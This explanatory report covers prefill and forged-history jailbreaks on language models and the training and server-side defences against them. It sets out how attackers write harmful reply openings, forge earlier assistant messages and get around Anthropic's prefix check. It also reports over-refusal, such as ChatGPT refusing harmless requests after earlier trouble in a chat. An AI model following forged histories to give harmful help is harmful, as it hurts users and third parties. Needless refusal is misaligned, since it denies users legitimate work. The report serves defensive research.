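The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate as much as the number of tries. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best strategy had a success rate of 88% according to one of Struppek and colleagues' judges and 97% according to the other, but 32% when both had to agree on the same reply. If one judge flags only the first variant and the other flags only the second, the request counts as a success for each judge separately but as a failure on the combined measure. The model therefore appears robust partly because the judges disagree.

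*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that comparisons between models can mislead when a judge's error rate varies by model, even if everything else is the same. This could plausibly happen with replies that mix harmful reasoning with a final refusal. Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case of judging error with requests translated into less common languages. A check for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of them as successes, while a model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 2.7%. In many of the supposed successes, the chatbot had only translated the request back into English.

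Researchers can also require an attack to work repeatedly. If an opening succeeds on half of all tries, it will work at least once in five tries 97% of the time, but on all five only 3% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that rates can fall sharply under such a stricter threshold, because some prompts pass a single trial by luck. The stricter figure is useful for comparing attacks, but the chance of at least one success is more relevant to a model's safety, since a user who wants one harmful answer can discard the failures. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the spread across an attack's variants along with any single rate. A single rate would hide, for example, the range from 20% to 74% between prefill strategies.

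A high success rate may also come from searching for openings that work on a particular model. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis cite research from 2025 in which openings adapted to the target succeeded more than 99% of the time on several models, including closed ones, without access to the models' parameters. The research found that the opening shifted the probabilities for the next token from refusal towards compliance. This fits the shallow account of refusal training, but it doesn't establish whether a model would break off later, as Gemma did. Adding a prefill to attacks made through the user's message raised their success by 10 to 15 percentage points. The size of that gain has to be judged against the starting rate, because an attack that already works 85% of the time can gain at most 15 points.

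### When the user runs the model

DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B, both open-weight, were among the models that scored 0% in Trend Micro's test. Amazon's cloud service, which hosted them, rejects any request whose last message is not from the user. When Struppek and colleagues ran the models themselves, the any-strategy rates were 99% for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 98% for Llama-3.1-8B. The 0% scores reflect Amazon's rule, which doesn't apply when someone downloads a model and runs it elsewhere. Common programs for running models, such as Ollama and vLLM, accept a final assistant message by default. An administrator can add a check on other people's requests, but a user who is also the administrator can remove it.

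The same is true of filters on the input or output, so any protection against these users has to be in the parameters. Developers can train a model to refuse after a supplied opening, as *INSEP* (2026) did with 86 openings. But users can edit the parameters too. In Struppek and colleagues' comparison, with five tries per request, the uncensored versions of Qwen3-Next Thinking, Qwen3-Next Instruct and gpt-oss-120b answered 78%, 92% and 98% of the harmful requests. Resistance to prefills would still help against people who can add a line of text but don't know how to change a model or where to find a changed one.

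The results also roughly limit what a developer could guarantee. With its reasoning skipped, gpt-oss-120b gave a harmful answer to 162 of the 179 requests under at least one of the best strategy's five variants. At least 162 of the 895 replies, or 18%, were therefore harmful. If the judges were right, a developer cannot guarantee safety across these histories with ε, the highest allowed chance of a harmful reply, much below 18%.

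## Training models on tampered conversations

In ordinary refusal training, nearly all the assistant messages are acceptable to the developer. Developers can also train the model to continue safely from conversations in which the assistant's part already contains harmful text. This protection is stored in the model's parameters, so a downloaded model keeps it. What a model can learn from such conversations depends partly on whether it can detect that it didn't write some of the text.

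### Whether a model recognises its own words

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) with 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model would choose a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn. Harmful text would have made the results ambiguous, because a model that stops continuing it may be objecting to the content without noticing that the words aren't its own. For each of eight models, the researchers kept only the questions that the model answered the same way in all seven wordings.

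The researchers then inserted text arguing for or against the model's usual choice. They put it in the model's reasoning, in the first 25 or so words of its reply, or in a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final answer. They counted a model as resisting if it ended up disagreeing with the inserted text. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether it had written all the assistant text itself, and allowed only a fixed one-line answer.

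Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. Under the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected almost nothing.

The 95% probably overstates how well Opus 4.5 recognizes its own writing. Outsiders can't write text into a closed model's hidden reasoning, so the researchers put it in the visible reply, inside a tag that marks reasoning. When Opus 4.5 explained how it had detected these insertions, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, mainly that tag. For forged earlier replies, it most often cited an unfamiliar voice (69%) or a contradiction with its latest answer (50%). The contradiction arose only because the model had already departed from the forged reply before anyone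 asked about it.

Across models, detecting a forgery was almost unrelated to resisting it, with a correlation of 0.08. After a forged earlier reply, Opus 4.5 resisted without noticing the forgery in 28% of trials, and noticed it but went along in 4%. When the opening of the current reply was forged, it resisted without noticing in 12% of trials, and noticed but went along in 28%. Having another AI model reword the inserted text raised the Claude models' odds of detection by a factor of 5 to 23, but hardly changed resistance. Resistance depended mostly on whether the text opposed the model's own preference.

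If models infer the speaker from style, an idea called role confusion, then rewording inserted text should weaken its influence. These results don't support that prediction, but other AI assistants did the rewording, so the text may still have sounded like an assistant.

Stray formatting inflated some results. In transcripts of AI agents fixing software, a testing tool had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded, while Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful runs. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner comparison in which 14 models read the same conversations, with some assistant messages replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, and given one original and one replaced message, it would rate the replaced one as more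 suspicious about 80% of the time. But the models almost never mentioned a replacement when the researchers only asked them to continue.

### Replies that begin badly and recover

Qi and colleagues, who had traced the weakness to the first few tokens of a reply, tested a fix in 2024. Each training example contained a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They cut the harmful answer off after k tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal, even if the two didn't fit together. If cake recipes were forbidden, the text might read "Step 1: Preheat the I can't help with that."

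Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

α × E[−log P(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(y′ | x′)],

where E is an average over examples. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely after the first k harmful tokens. In the second term, x′ is a harmless request and y′ is the answer the model gave before this training, which discourages changes to its ordinary behaviour. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. In half of the harmful examples k is 0, so the model still practises refusing from the start, and in the rest k is a random number from 1 to 100.

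With only 256 harmful examples, this training cut the success rate of prefills on Llama 2 7B from 42–57% to 3–5%. The success rate of an attack that repeatedly changes the sampling settings fell from 55% to 11%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe on a copy of Llama 3 8B, and the success rate of 10-token prefills fell from 81.5% to 0.6%.

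Both groups tested openings of at most 40 tokens, well within the range used in training. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the inserted-marker method, tried 500 tokens on a version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training. It refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The original model almost never refused, so this is a large improvement, but attackers can still weaken the protection just by writing a longer opening. Another 50 steps of training on ordinary instructions also cut the refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. People often fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes, and they could remove this protection without meaning to.

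More attacks have succeeded against models trained with other methods. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes a method that reduced the success rate of prefill attacks on Qwen3 8B to 44.5%, compared with 69% to 73% for competing methods.

A model could also abandon a bad opening and start again. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) summarises earlier work that trained models to produce a special reset token, which discards the reply so far and restarts it. This removes the harmful opening from the input, so the model no longer has to contradict it. The method works only if the software carries out the reset when the model produces the token.

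### Practising with bad reasoning

Models that reason before answering need a different kind of training, because an attacker can write the start of their reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and had the others continue from it. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, answered 35% of harmful requests safely, down from 72%.

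Their training method, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning. The 5,000 training prompts consist of 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. For half of the prompts in the first two groups, the researchers insert up to 500 words of bad reasoning written by another model. This reasoning favours helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The score depends on the request and the final answer, so a model that follows the inserted reasoning scores badly in both cases. The model is trained only on the tokens after the insertion.

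| 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama | Before training | Same training without inserted reasoning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 58% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Safe answers when the reasoning starts badly | 45% | 79% | 99% |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests that sound harmful | 90% | 78% | 92% |

The middle column matters most because it separates the effect of the bad reasoning from the effect of further safety training. Ordinary training already made the model almost perfectly safe on direct requests, but left about a fifth of the manipulated cases unsafe and made the model less helpful.

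The share of training requests given bad reasoning also matters. In an experiment that inserted bad reasoning only for harmful requests, the model was less safe when all of those requests received it than when half did. Peng and colleagues explain that when all of them do, the model never practises starting safely by itself. A larger share also made the model less helpful on harmless requests. Inserting good reasoning worked worse than inserting none, since the model could score well by following it.

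RECAP was also effective when an attacker wrote all of the reasoning and the model wrote only the final answer. The two models tested answered safely 98% and 96% of the time after RECAP, compared with 70% and 73% after ordinary training. However, the judge read only final answers, so it would have rated a refusal as safe even if it followed harmful reasoning, a pattern that Struppek and colleagues often saw.

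### Several ways to refuse

In many models, refusal depends on a single direction in the activations, and the model complies with harmful requests once someone removes that direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call this fail-open, like an electric lock that releases when the power goes out. They train the model to develop backup ways of refusing.

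Their program finds the direction that refusal depends on, removes it from the activations and trains the model to refuse without it. It then looks for the direction the retrained model relies on, and repeats the process up to ten times, each time removing every direction found so far. If the columns of the matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors covering those directions, the program replaces each activation h with

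h − QQᵀh.

With those directions removed, training makes the model more likely to refuse 5,000 harmful requests. With the directions left in place, it also penalises changes in the model's answers to 4,700 harmless requests, including 200 that only sound harmful.

On Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. The rate rose to 97% in a version whose training removed only the latest direction each time. Across five models, six attacks through the user's message succeeded 1.6% of the time on average.

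Prefills were harder to stop. Their average success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but they still succeeded between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B, the same model that kept refusing with all ten directions removed. This is probably because the training examples contained no harmful openings, so the model learned several ways to refuse at the start of a reply but wasn't trained to refuse partway through one.

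### Restoring refusal while the model writes

A service can also intervene during the reply without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues turned their finding about the assistant marker into a defence called Any-Depth Alignment. Every 100 tokens or so, the service copies the unfinished reply, adds a fresh assistant marker and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the service ends the reply there. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original reply. A faster version runs a classifier on the model's activations at the marker instead of generating the 20 tokens.

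After 500-token harmful openings on Gemma 2 9B, the first version refused 79% to 94% of the time, and the classifier refused at least 99.7% of the time. After 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the classifier still stopped over 99% of attacks with 100-token openings. Fine-tuning evidently changed what the model wrote more than it changed the model's ability to represent harm.

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) changes the activations themselves. Yang, Zhao and Li tracked two signals inside models as they read a prefill: a refusal signal, linked to words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness signal, linked to words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both weakened as the prefill went on. By the end, the refusal signal had dropped to its usual level for harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal was still above its usual level for such requests. This is consistent with Kwon's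 results on smaller models.

The method reads both signals at the assistant marker, before the prefill begins. If neither is clearly higher than usual for a harmless request, it does nothing. Otherwise it sets a target,

target = ρ × max(refusal signal, harmfulness signal),

where ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. As the model reads the prefill, J-Anchor adds back enough of the refusal pattern to reach the target wherever the signal falls short. It keeps watching while the model writes, and steps in again if refusal drops below its original level.

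Yang and colleagues compared J-Anchor with both versions of Any-Depth Alignment. In each cell below, the first number is the success rate of 500-token prefills on one set of harmful requests. The second is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model refused with no attack.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% / 8% | 92% / 12% | 92% / 6% |
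| Inserted marker, short continuation | 6% / 41% | 0.3% / 38% | 0% / 48% |
| Inserted marker, classifier | 0.3% / 8% | 9% / 60% | 1% / 41% |
| J-Anchor | 0.3% / 8% | 0% / 16% | 0% / 6% |

These figures conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that Gemma 2 9B refused only 6% and 0.4% of such requests with the two versions of their method. The two tests used different models, and researchers promoting a rival method ran the later one, so it remains unclear how much the method over-refuses. A company would have to measure this on its own model.

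With J-Anchor, 500-token prefills still succeeded 11.5% of the time on a fourth model, Qwen3 8B. On Gemma 4, pushing the activations in random directions stopped attacks almost as well as restoring refusal did, so J-Anchor may work there partly by disrupting the activations. J-Anchor also needs the check at the start, because without it Qwen3.5's score on a maths test fell from 87% to 43%.

Both defences work only if the operator keeps them switched on. J-Anchor also assumes that the reading at the marker comes from before the attack. This is true of a prefill, but a forged earlier message comes before the marker, so it could weaken the signal that J-Anchor tries to preserve. Yang and colleagues tested only prefills.

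### Training on forged earlier turns

Very little published work trains models on forged messages earlier in the conversation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), a study of tampered chat histories, recommends adding such cases to safety training so that models learn to correct themselves "regardless of prior consent". Most of the closest related work concerns attackers who steer a conversation through their own messages. *TRACE* (2026) describes training on whole adversarial conversations, which lowered the success of seven attacks on each of two models. *MUSE* (2025) reports attack success up to 24% lower than with a standard training method. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), another model creates a training target by rewriting a harmful reply within a conversation as a refusal. These results don't show how well the trained models would resist a forger who makes the opposite change, replacing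 a refusal with a harmful reply.

For example, suppose a bookshop's chatbot must not reveal how novels end, a harmless stand-in for a real refusal. In the original conversation, a customer asks who committed the murder, and the chatbot declines but offers a clue. The developer replaces that reply with one that discusses the plot and offers to name the murderer, then adds a customer message accepting the offer. The target reply declines without accusing the customer of forging anything: "I don't give away endings, but look again at who had the key in chapter two."

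Training then minimises

−log P(target reply | tampered history).

The developer must compute the training loss only on the tokens of the target reply. If the loss also included the forged reply, the model would learn to offer spoilers itself.

On its own, this example could teach the model to refuse whenever an earlier reply looks unusual. The developer therefore needs a second example in which the forged reply offers to recommend a similar novel, the customer accepts, and the target reply recommends one. The customer's last message is the same in both examples, so the model has to use the preceding offer to determine what the customer wants. RECAP's results suggest that the balance between the two kinds of example matters, and that the training set should also keep plenty of untampered conversations.

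### What trained suspicion costs

Coalson and Hong measured over-refusal by asking 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, like how to kill a computer process. They compared their method with Qi and colleagues' recovery training.

| Model | Harmless questions answered originally | After recovery training | After fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 30% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 26% | 92% |
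| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94% | 98% | 96% |

Recovery training had severe side effects on three of the models. It had none on Gemma 2 9B, but it also gave that model little protection, cutting the average success of the six attacks only from 47.5% to 39.6%. Qi and colleagues used ordinary instructions in their comparison, so the small drop in win rate they reported didn't reveal these side effects. Each question accounts for two percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

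A model can also keep refusing requests after the original reason for refusing is gone. *The Violation State* (2026) describes ChatGPT refusing harmless requests, such as one for a modern kitchen, after earlier requests in the same chat had caused trouble. In 13 of 30 such chats, ChatGPT attributed the refusal to the earlier conversation, and in four it suggested starting a new one. A model's explanation of its own refusal is weak evidence of the cause, but the refusals would annoy users whatever the cause. A model trained to distrust altered text could similarly refuse harmless requests from someone who had edited a reply only to fix a wrong date.

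Even a warning about tampering can make a model back away from replies that nobody changed. When Wang and colleagues told Opus 4.5 in advance that someone might have inserted text, its resistance to opposing insertions rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. But it also wrongly backed away from its untampered earlier reply in 12% of cases, up from 1%.

Resistance can also spoil legitimate uses of prefill. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the inserted opening praised a weekend in the city. Opus 4.5 kept praising the city for a paragraph, then praised the countryside and said it would rather go there. Wang and colleagues counted this as successful resistance, but a travel company that had supplied the opening for an advertisement would have to discard the reply. Developers who write sample assistant messages to set a format could have similar problems. Studies of these defences usually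 report maths scores and general benchmarks, which might not reveal such problems.

Training models to spot forgeries would also make some safety tests harder to interpret, because those tests rely on forged histories, as the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests did. When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 about similar records of misbehaviour, it disowned the earlier messages in 88% of them. The researchers had no genuine records of serious misbehaviour for comparison, so they couldn't measure false alarms. If a model stops only because it recognises a forgery, the test doesn't show what it would do after a real misstep. Some of the low rates in the institute's tests could therefore be due to models recognising the forgery. Wang and colleagues recommend that testers measure detection and resistance separately and make inserted text as realistic as they can.

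### Whether the model should look for forgery at all

A model has to detect forgeries from clues such as style, which an attacker can imitate. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 detected fewer insertions when the forger had examples of the model's replies to copy.

False alarms are the other difficulty, because most conversations are honest. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains a hostile forgery, and a model detects 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 950 forgeries and 9,990 honest histories. Fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct, so refusing every flagged conversation would mostly affect honest users.

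*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) treats detection as a property of the whole system, not of the model's parameters. It also notes that model families differ in how they accept or resist the same inserted premise. A company that relied on its model to detect forgeries might therefore have to retest that ability whenever it changed models.

For harmful requests, the model usually doesn't need to identify who wrote the history. If instructions for making a poison are too dangerous to give, an earlier promise to give them doesn't justify doing so, even if the model really made it. The model should use the history to interpret the request, but shouldn't treat an earlier agreement as permission. Opus 4.5 already does something like this with harmless preferences, often returning to its own after a forged reply without detecting the forgery. Training for that behaviour seems better than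 training for detection, provided the examples also include many unfamiliar histories that the model should simply continue from.

The same approach works for many factual claims. If an earlier assistant message gives an unsafe dose of a painkiller, the model can reply that the dose is too high. It can't honestly reply "I never told you that", because it has no way to check whether it wrote the message.

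Some messages record facts that the model can't verify by reasoning, such as that a customer has passed an age check or approved a payment. Asking for confirmation every time makes honest customers repeat themselves, but a model that accepts the record lets a forger skip the check. Training can't teach the model which of these records are true, so the service has to check them before the model reads them.

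## Verifying the history before the model reads it

The service running a model is better placed than the model to check a conversation history, because every genuine reply passed through its servers. The service can store the conversation itself and ignore the client's version of earlier messages, or it can let the client keep the conversation but protect it with codes that only the service can produce. It can also refuse some kinds of input, such as an unfinished reply for the model to continue.

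After demonstrating the Context Compliance Attack, researchers at Microsoft recommended that services store or sign conversation histories. They expected storing every user's history to be expensive and thought signing would scale more easily.

### A chain of tags over four messages

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a function that turns a secret key K and some text into a short tag. Without the key, nobody can work out the tag for a new text, even after seeing many other texts with their tags. The service keeps K to itself, and for message i it computes

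tag_i = MAC_K(tag_{i−1}, role_i, text_i).

Each tag depends on its own message and, through the tag before it, on all the earlier messages.

Suppose a hotel's chatbot uses this scheme. A guest asks to keep the room until 2 p.m., and the chatbot answers that late checkout costs £30. The guest asks when breakfast ends, and the chatbot says 10 a.m. The server sends the newest tag with each reply, so the guest's client now holds four messages and tag_4. The guest rewrites the second message to say that late checkout is free, adds a fifth message asking the chatbot to confirm this, and sends everything back. Before the model reads any of it, the server recomputes the tags from the text it received. The tags below are invented and only four characters long.

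| Message | Tag for the original text | Tag for the text the guest sent back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question about checkout | 8f2c | 8f2c |
| 2. Chatbot's answer about the fee | 41d9 | e618 |
| 3. Question about breakfast | c07a | 09b4 |
| 4. Chatbot's answer about breakfast | 5be3 | 72fd |

The client supplied 5be3 as the last tag, but the server computes 72fd, so it rejects the request. The guest changed only one message, but the change affects every later tag, so the server only needs to compare the last one. To get the edit accepted, the guest would have to supply 72fd, which can't be computed without K. Real tags are often 256 bits long, so guessing one is infeasible.

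The same comparison catches other kinds of tampering. If the guest relabels one of their own messages as the chatbot's, role_i changes. If they move an answer under a different question or delete a message from the middle, tag_{i−1} changes for whatever follows.

The server must reject any assistant message without a valid tag, since a client that can edit the text can also delete the tag. The server must also mark where each field ends, or a client could shift characters from one field to the next without changing the combined input. If every conversation started from the same tag_0, a history from one account would pass the check in another. The server can prevent this by computing tag_0 from the account, the model and the system prompt.

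### Genuine replies, pasted dialogues and tool results

If the guest regenerates the answer about the fee twenty times, the server issues twenty valid tags, all following from tag_1. The guest can keep the one reply in which the chatbot mistakenly waives the charge, and it will pass verification. To detect this, the server has to store some record, such as the newest tag in each conversation. It could then reject any request that continues from an older tag, but this would also stop people from editing a question or retrying a reply.

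Tags make rare replies much harder to use. Without tag checks, a user can forge a one-in-ten-million reply immediately. Once the server checks tags, the user has to regenerate until the model writes that reply, which is practical only for fairly common replies.

The guest could also paste a made-up dialogue into a single user message, with lines in which the chatbot agrees to free late checkout. The server would correctly tag it as the guest's text, but the model may still treat the chatbot's lines somewhat like its own, because models partly infer the speaker from style. Even with tagging, the server still needs to encode template markers in the guest's text.

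Tool results have a similar weakness. In many systems, the client runs the tools and returns the results to the service. If the client reports that an age check succeeded, a tag shows only that the client sent that report. To rely on the result, the service has to query the age-check provider directly or have the provider sign its answer.

None of this works on a model that users run on their own computers. Microsoft suggests modifying such models so that they reject any history with an invalid signature. But the model's new replies would need valid signatures, so the signing key would have to be on the user's computer. A user could extract the key and use it to sign any history, or edit the software to remove the check.

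### What OpenAI's stored conversations accept

Storing a conversation on a server protects it only if the client has no other way to write to it. OpenAI offers developers stored conversations as an alternative to sending the whole history themselves. It keeps individual responses for 30 days by default, but the items in a stored conversation have no such limit.

Developers can put their own assistant messages into these conversations, so the fact that OpenAI stores a conversation doesn't show that a model wrote the assistant's part. According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a new conversation can start with up to 20 items, including assistant messages, which OpenAI again presumes the model generated. Developers can also add up to 20 items at a time to an existing conversation, and OpenAI's *Items* lists a command for deleting items. In the forum thread *`responses` corrupts previous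 conversations `assistant` item*, someone investigating a suspected bug posted a script that creates an empty conversation and adds a "hard-coded" assistant message before any model has replied.

These commands require the developer's access key, which a hotel guest using the chatbot on a website doesn't have. The hotel can protect the record by keeping the key on its own server and accepting only new user messages from the browser. With a stateless interface, the hotel could get the same protection by keeping the history in its own database. Neither setup protects against developers themselves, including anyone who signs up for a key to attack the model.

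In November 2026, Anthropic added message threads to its developer interface as a test feature. The client sends only the new messages, and the server stores the rest. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. In its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic presents threads as a way to make requests smaller and replies faster, and doesn't mention forgery. Because threads are deleted so soon, a client presumably has to keep its own copy of a conversation and send it again to resume it the next day.

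### Refusing unfinished replies

The simplest rule is to reject any request that ends with an assistant message. The server checks only the role of the last message, so it needs no key or database. The rule removes every history that stops partway through a reply from the set H of histories that the guarantee has to cover.

Anthropic adopted this rule in February 2026 with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Thinking* says the rule also covers Mythos Preview and applies whether or not the model reasons first. On older models, developers could prefill only when reasoning was off.

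The change broke programs that had never deliberately used prefill. In a forum thread titled *Bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that sessions with Claude models ran normally for several turns and then crashed with the prefill error. One crash came after the session had used 130 credits without producing anything useful. The user suspected the tool sometimes put an assistant message last when it assembled the history.

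Other software avoids the error automatically. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes how Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents, adds a user message to the end of a conversation if the last message is from the assistant and the model doesn't support prefill. This keeps the program running, but it also turns text supplied as the start of the model's reply into a forged earlier message. That is probably a weaker attack, so the ban on prefill still helps even when software works around the error.

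### Encrypted reasoning in the client's hands

Anthropic also has a check similar to the tag chain, but it protects the model's reasoning, not its replies. When a Claude model reasons before answering, the developer receives a "thinking block". Its readable part is either a summary or empty, and its "signature" field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The client sends the block back with the next request, and the server decrypts the copy so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

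*Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), an article on Matthew Green's cryptography blog, explains why a company would send a client data that the client can't read. A service that is stateless or promises to keep no data doesn't have the model's reasoning after it produces a reply. Encryption lets the client keep the reasoning for the server without being able to read it. OpenAI's *List items* describes the same approach, with encrypted reasoning tokens for conversations that OpenAI doesn't store.

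The encryption also prevents clients from writing their own text under Claude's reasoning label, which attackers did with many open-weight models. The server uses the signature field to verify that Claude generated a reasoning block, and if the block's readable part was empty, it ignores any text the client adds there. Clients can still imitate the style of Claude's reasoning in a user message.

In May 2026, Green's blog reported tests of what this protection covered. The encrypted fields authenticated one another, so changing one or replacing it with one from another block caused a failure. But the tester could "mess with everything else", including the messages around the block.

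### The prefix check

Anthropic closed much of that gap in September 2026 with what it calls preserved thinking. Its developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, lists what a reasoning block depends on: the system prompt, the list of tools, every earlier message, the model and, for some models, the account. When a client sends a block back, the server runs a prefix check to see whether anything before the block has changed.

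If the check fails, the request returns an error by default. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, the error usually names what changed, such as the system prompt or the first message that differs. Resending the same request doesn't help.

Anthropic introduced the check with Claude Fable 5.1, for accounts created on or after 31 August, according to the 1 September entry in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The same rule applies to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic has applied the check to every account using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since it released those models on 9 November. It started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there.

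The abuse is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's help page, also called *Preserved thinking*, explains that a user could edit the conversation before a reasoning block to get Claude to "decrypt and print its reasoning". Competitors could then collect that reasoning at scale through thousands of fake accounts and train on it. Anthropic argues that a model trained this way could gain dangerous capabilities without Anthropic's safeguards. This safety concern is about models that other people might build, not about whether Claude refuses a request in an edited conversation.

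The account rule has the same purpose. A reasoning block from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If another account sends the block, the server drops it without an error and the model answers without that reasoning. The rule makes it harder for distillers to move their collected conversations to new accounts after a ban. It also protects private information in the reasoning if someone shares or leaks a conversation.

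### How an edited history still gets through

A developer whose request fails the prefix check can still get the model to read the edited messages by giving up reasoning blocks. One setting makes the server drop the affected blocks and continue. The developer can also delete every reasoning block from the history and resend it, which Anthropic recommends as a fix.

A history written entirely by hand contains no reasoning blocks, so the prefix check has nothing to compare. The Context Compliance Attack uses this kind of history, so the check would not stop it. Whether Fable 5.2 would comply depends on its training and Anthropic's other safeguards.

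A client can add a forged message and keep the genuine reasoning. Anthropic allows developers to add a reply from another company's model as ordinary text at the end of the conversation, and says that Claude's earlier reasoning remains valid. This rule is sensible for programs that use several models, but the server can't verify whether another model or the user wrote the text.

As Anthropic describes the prefix check, it would also miss a change to text after the last reasoning block. Suppose both of the chatbot's replies in the hotel conversation, messages 2 and 4, begin with a reasoning block. The block in message 4 depends on messages 1 to 3, so it fails the check if someone changes the answer about the fee in message 2. But the answer about breakfast comes after that block, and no later block exists yet to depend on it. Anthropic separately checks that the reasoning blocks in the latest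 reply are unaltered, and it tells developers to return the whole reply unchanged. If an altered answer did get through, the next reasoning block would depend on the altered version, and later checks would treat that version as the original.

The following table compares these methods, assuming that the storage service accepts only new user messages and that the service with tags rejects untagged assistant text.

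| What the client does | Storage | Tag chain | Prefill ban | Prefix check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alters an earlier reply | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed | Stopped only if the client keeps later reasoning |
| Writes a whole history by hand | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writes the start of the current reply | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not covered, but the same models ban prefill |
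| Keeps the best of several genuine replies | Allowed, unless the service limits retries | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pastes a made-up dialogue into a user message | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The prefix check already implements most of a tag chain. To make it detect forged replies, Anthropic would have to extend it to visible text and reject assistant messages without proof of origin. The second change would be harder for developers, because many have legitimate reasons to send such messages.

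### Storage and privacy

Storing a conversation on the server costs less than running a model on it, and can greatly reduce how much the client uploads. In a conversation of 100 exchanges with 1,000 tokens each, a client that resends the history every time uploads about 5 million tokens in total, while a client whose conversation is stored uploads fewer than 100,000. The model still has to process the earlier messages, so the saving in computation is much smaller.

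Privacy is a more serious obstacle. Some business customers choose a service because it keeps nothing. OpenAI promises eligible customers that it doesn't retain prompts or replies after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the setting that stores a response is always off for these customers, even if a request sets it to on. A service can offer them tags instead, because it then needs to keep only the key.

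The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that these models, Anthropic's strongest, require 30 days of data retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. On Anthropic's own platform, requests from organisations without the required retention return an error. Anthropic has therefore already asked customers of these models to accept much of the privacy risk of storage. But the models still read whatever history the client sends, so retention alone does not prevent forged messages.

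Verification also makes it harder to remove private information. If the guest typed a card number into the first message, deleting the number would change all four tags. Anthropic's reasoning blocks have the same problem, and Anthropic tells developers who remove a secret to delete every reasoning block after the secret's first appearance.

A service could reduce this problem by computing each tag from a cryptographic fingerprint of the text. The client could then delete the message containing the card number but keep its fingerprint, and the server could detect where a message was missing. But a user could remove a refusal in the same way, so the service would have to decide which deletions to accept.

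### Programs that rewrite history for good reasons

Many programs change earlier messages as part of normal operation. Anthropic's list of causes of failed checks includes reordered turns, rebuilt tool lists, and reminders that a program inserts for one turn and then removes. The most common cause is probably compaction by a client that keeps the recent messages and their reasoning.

Anthropic addresses this by letting developers add to a conversation where they would previously have edited it. Its *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes how to append a new instruction without changing the original system prompt. Similarly, a test feature keeps a reminder in the history but shows it to the model only during the current turn. Both methods also save money because the service can reuse its earlier processing of an unchanged history.

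The service can handle compaction by writing the summary itself. Anthropic's version, also in testing, can summarise older turns while keeping the latest ones word for word, and it never triggers the error. A service with a tag chain could tag its own summary and start a new chain from there. However, the summary is only as reliable as the messages it is based on. If the hotel guest had claimed that the manager waived the fee, and the summary recorded this as a fact, the service would have put its own tag on the guest's claim.

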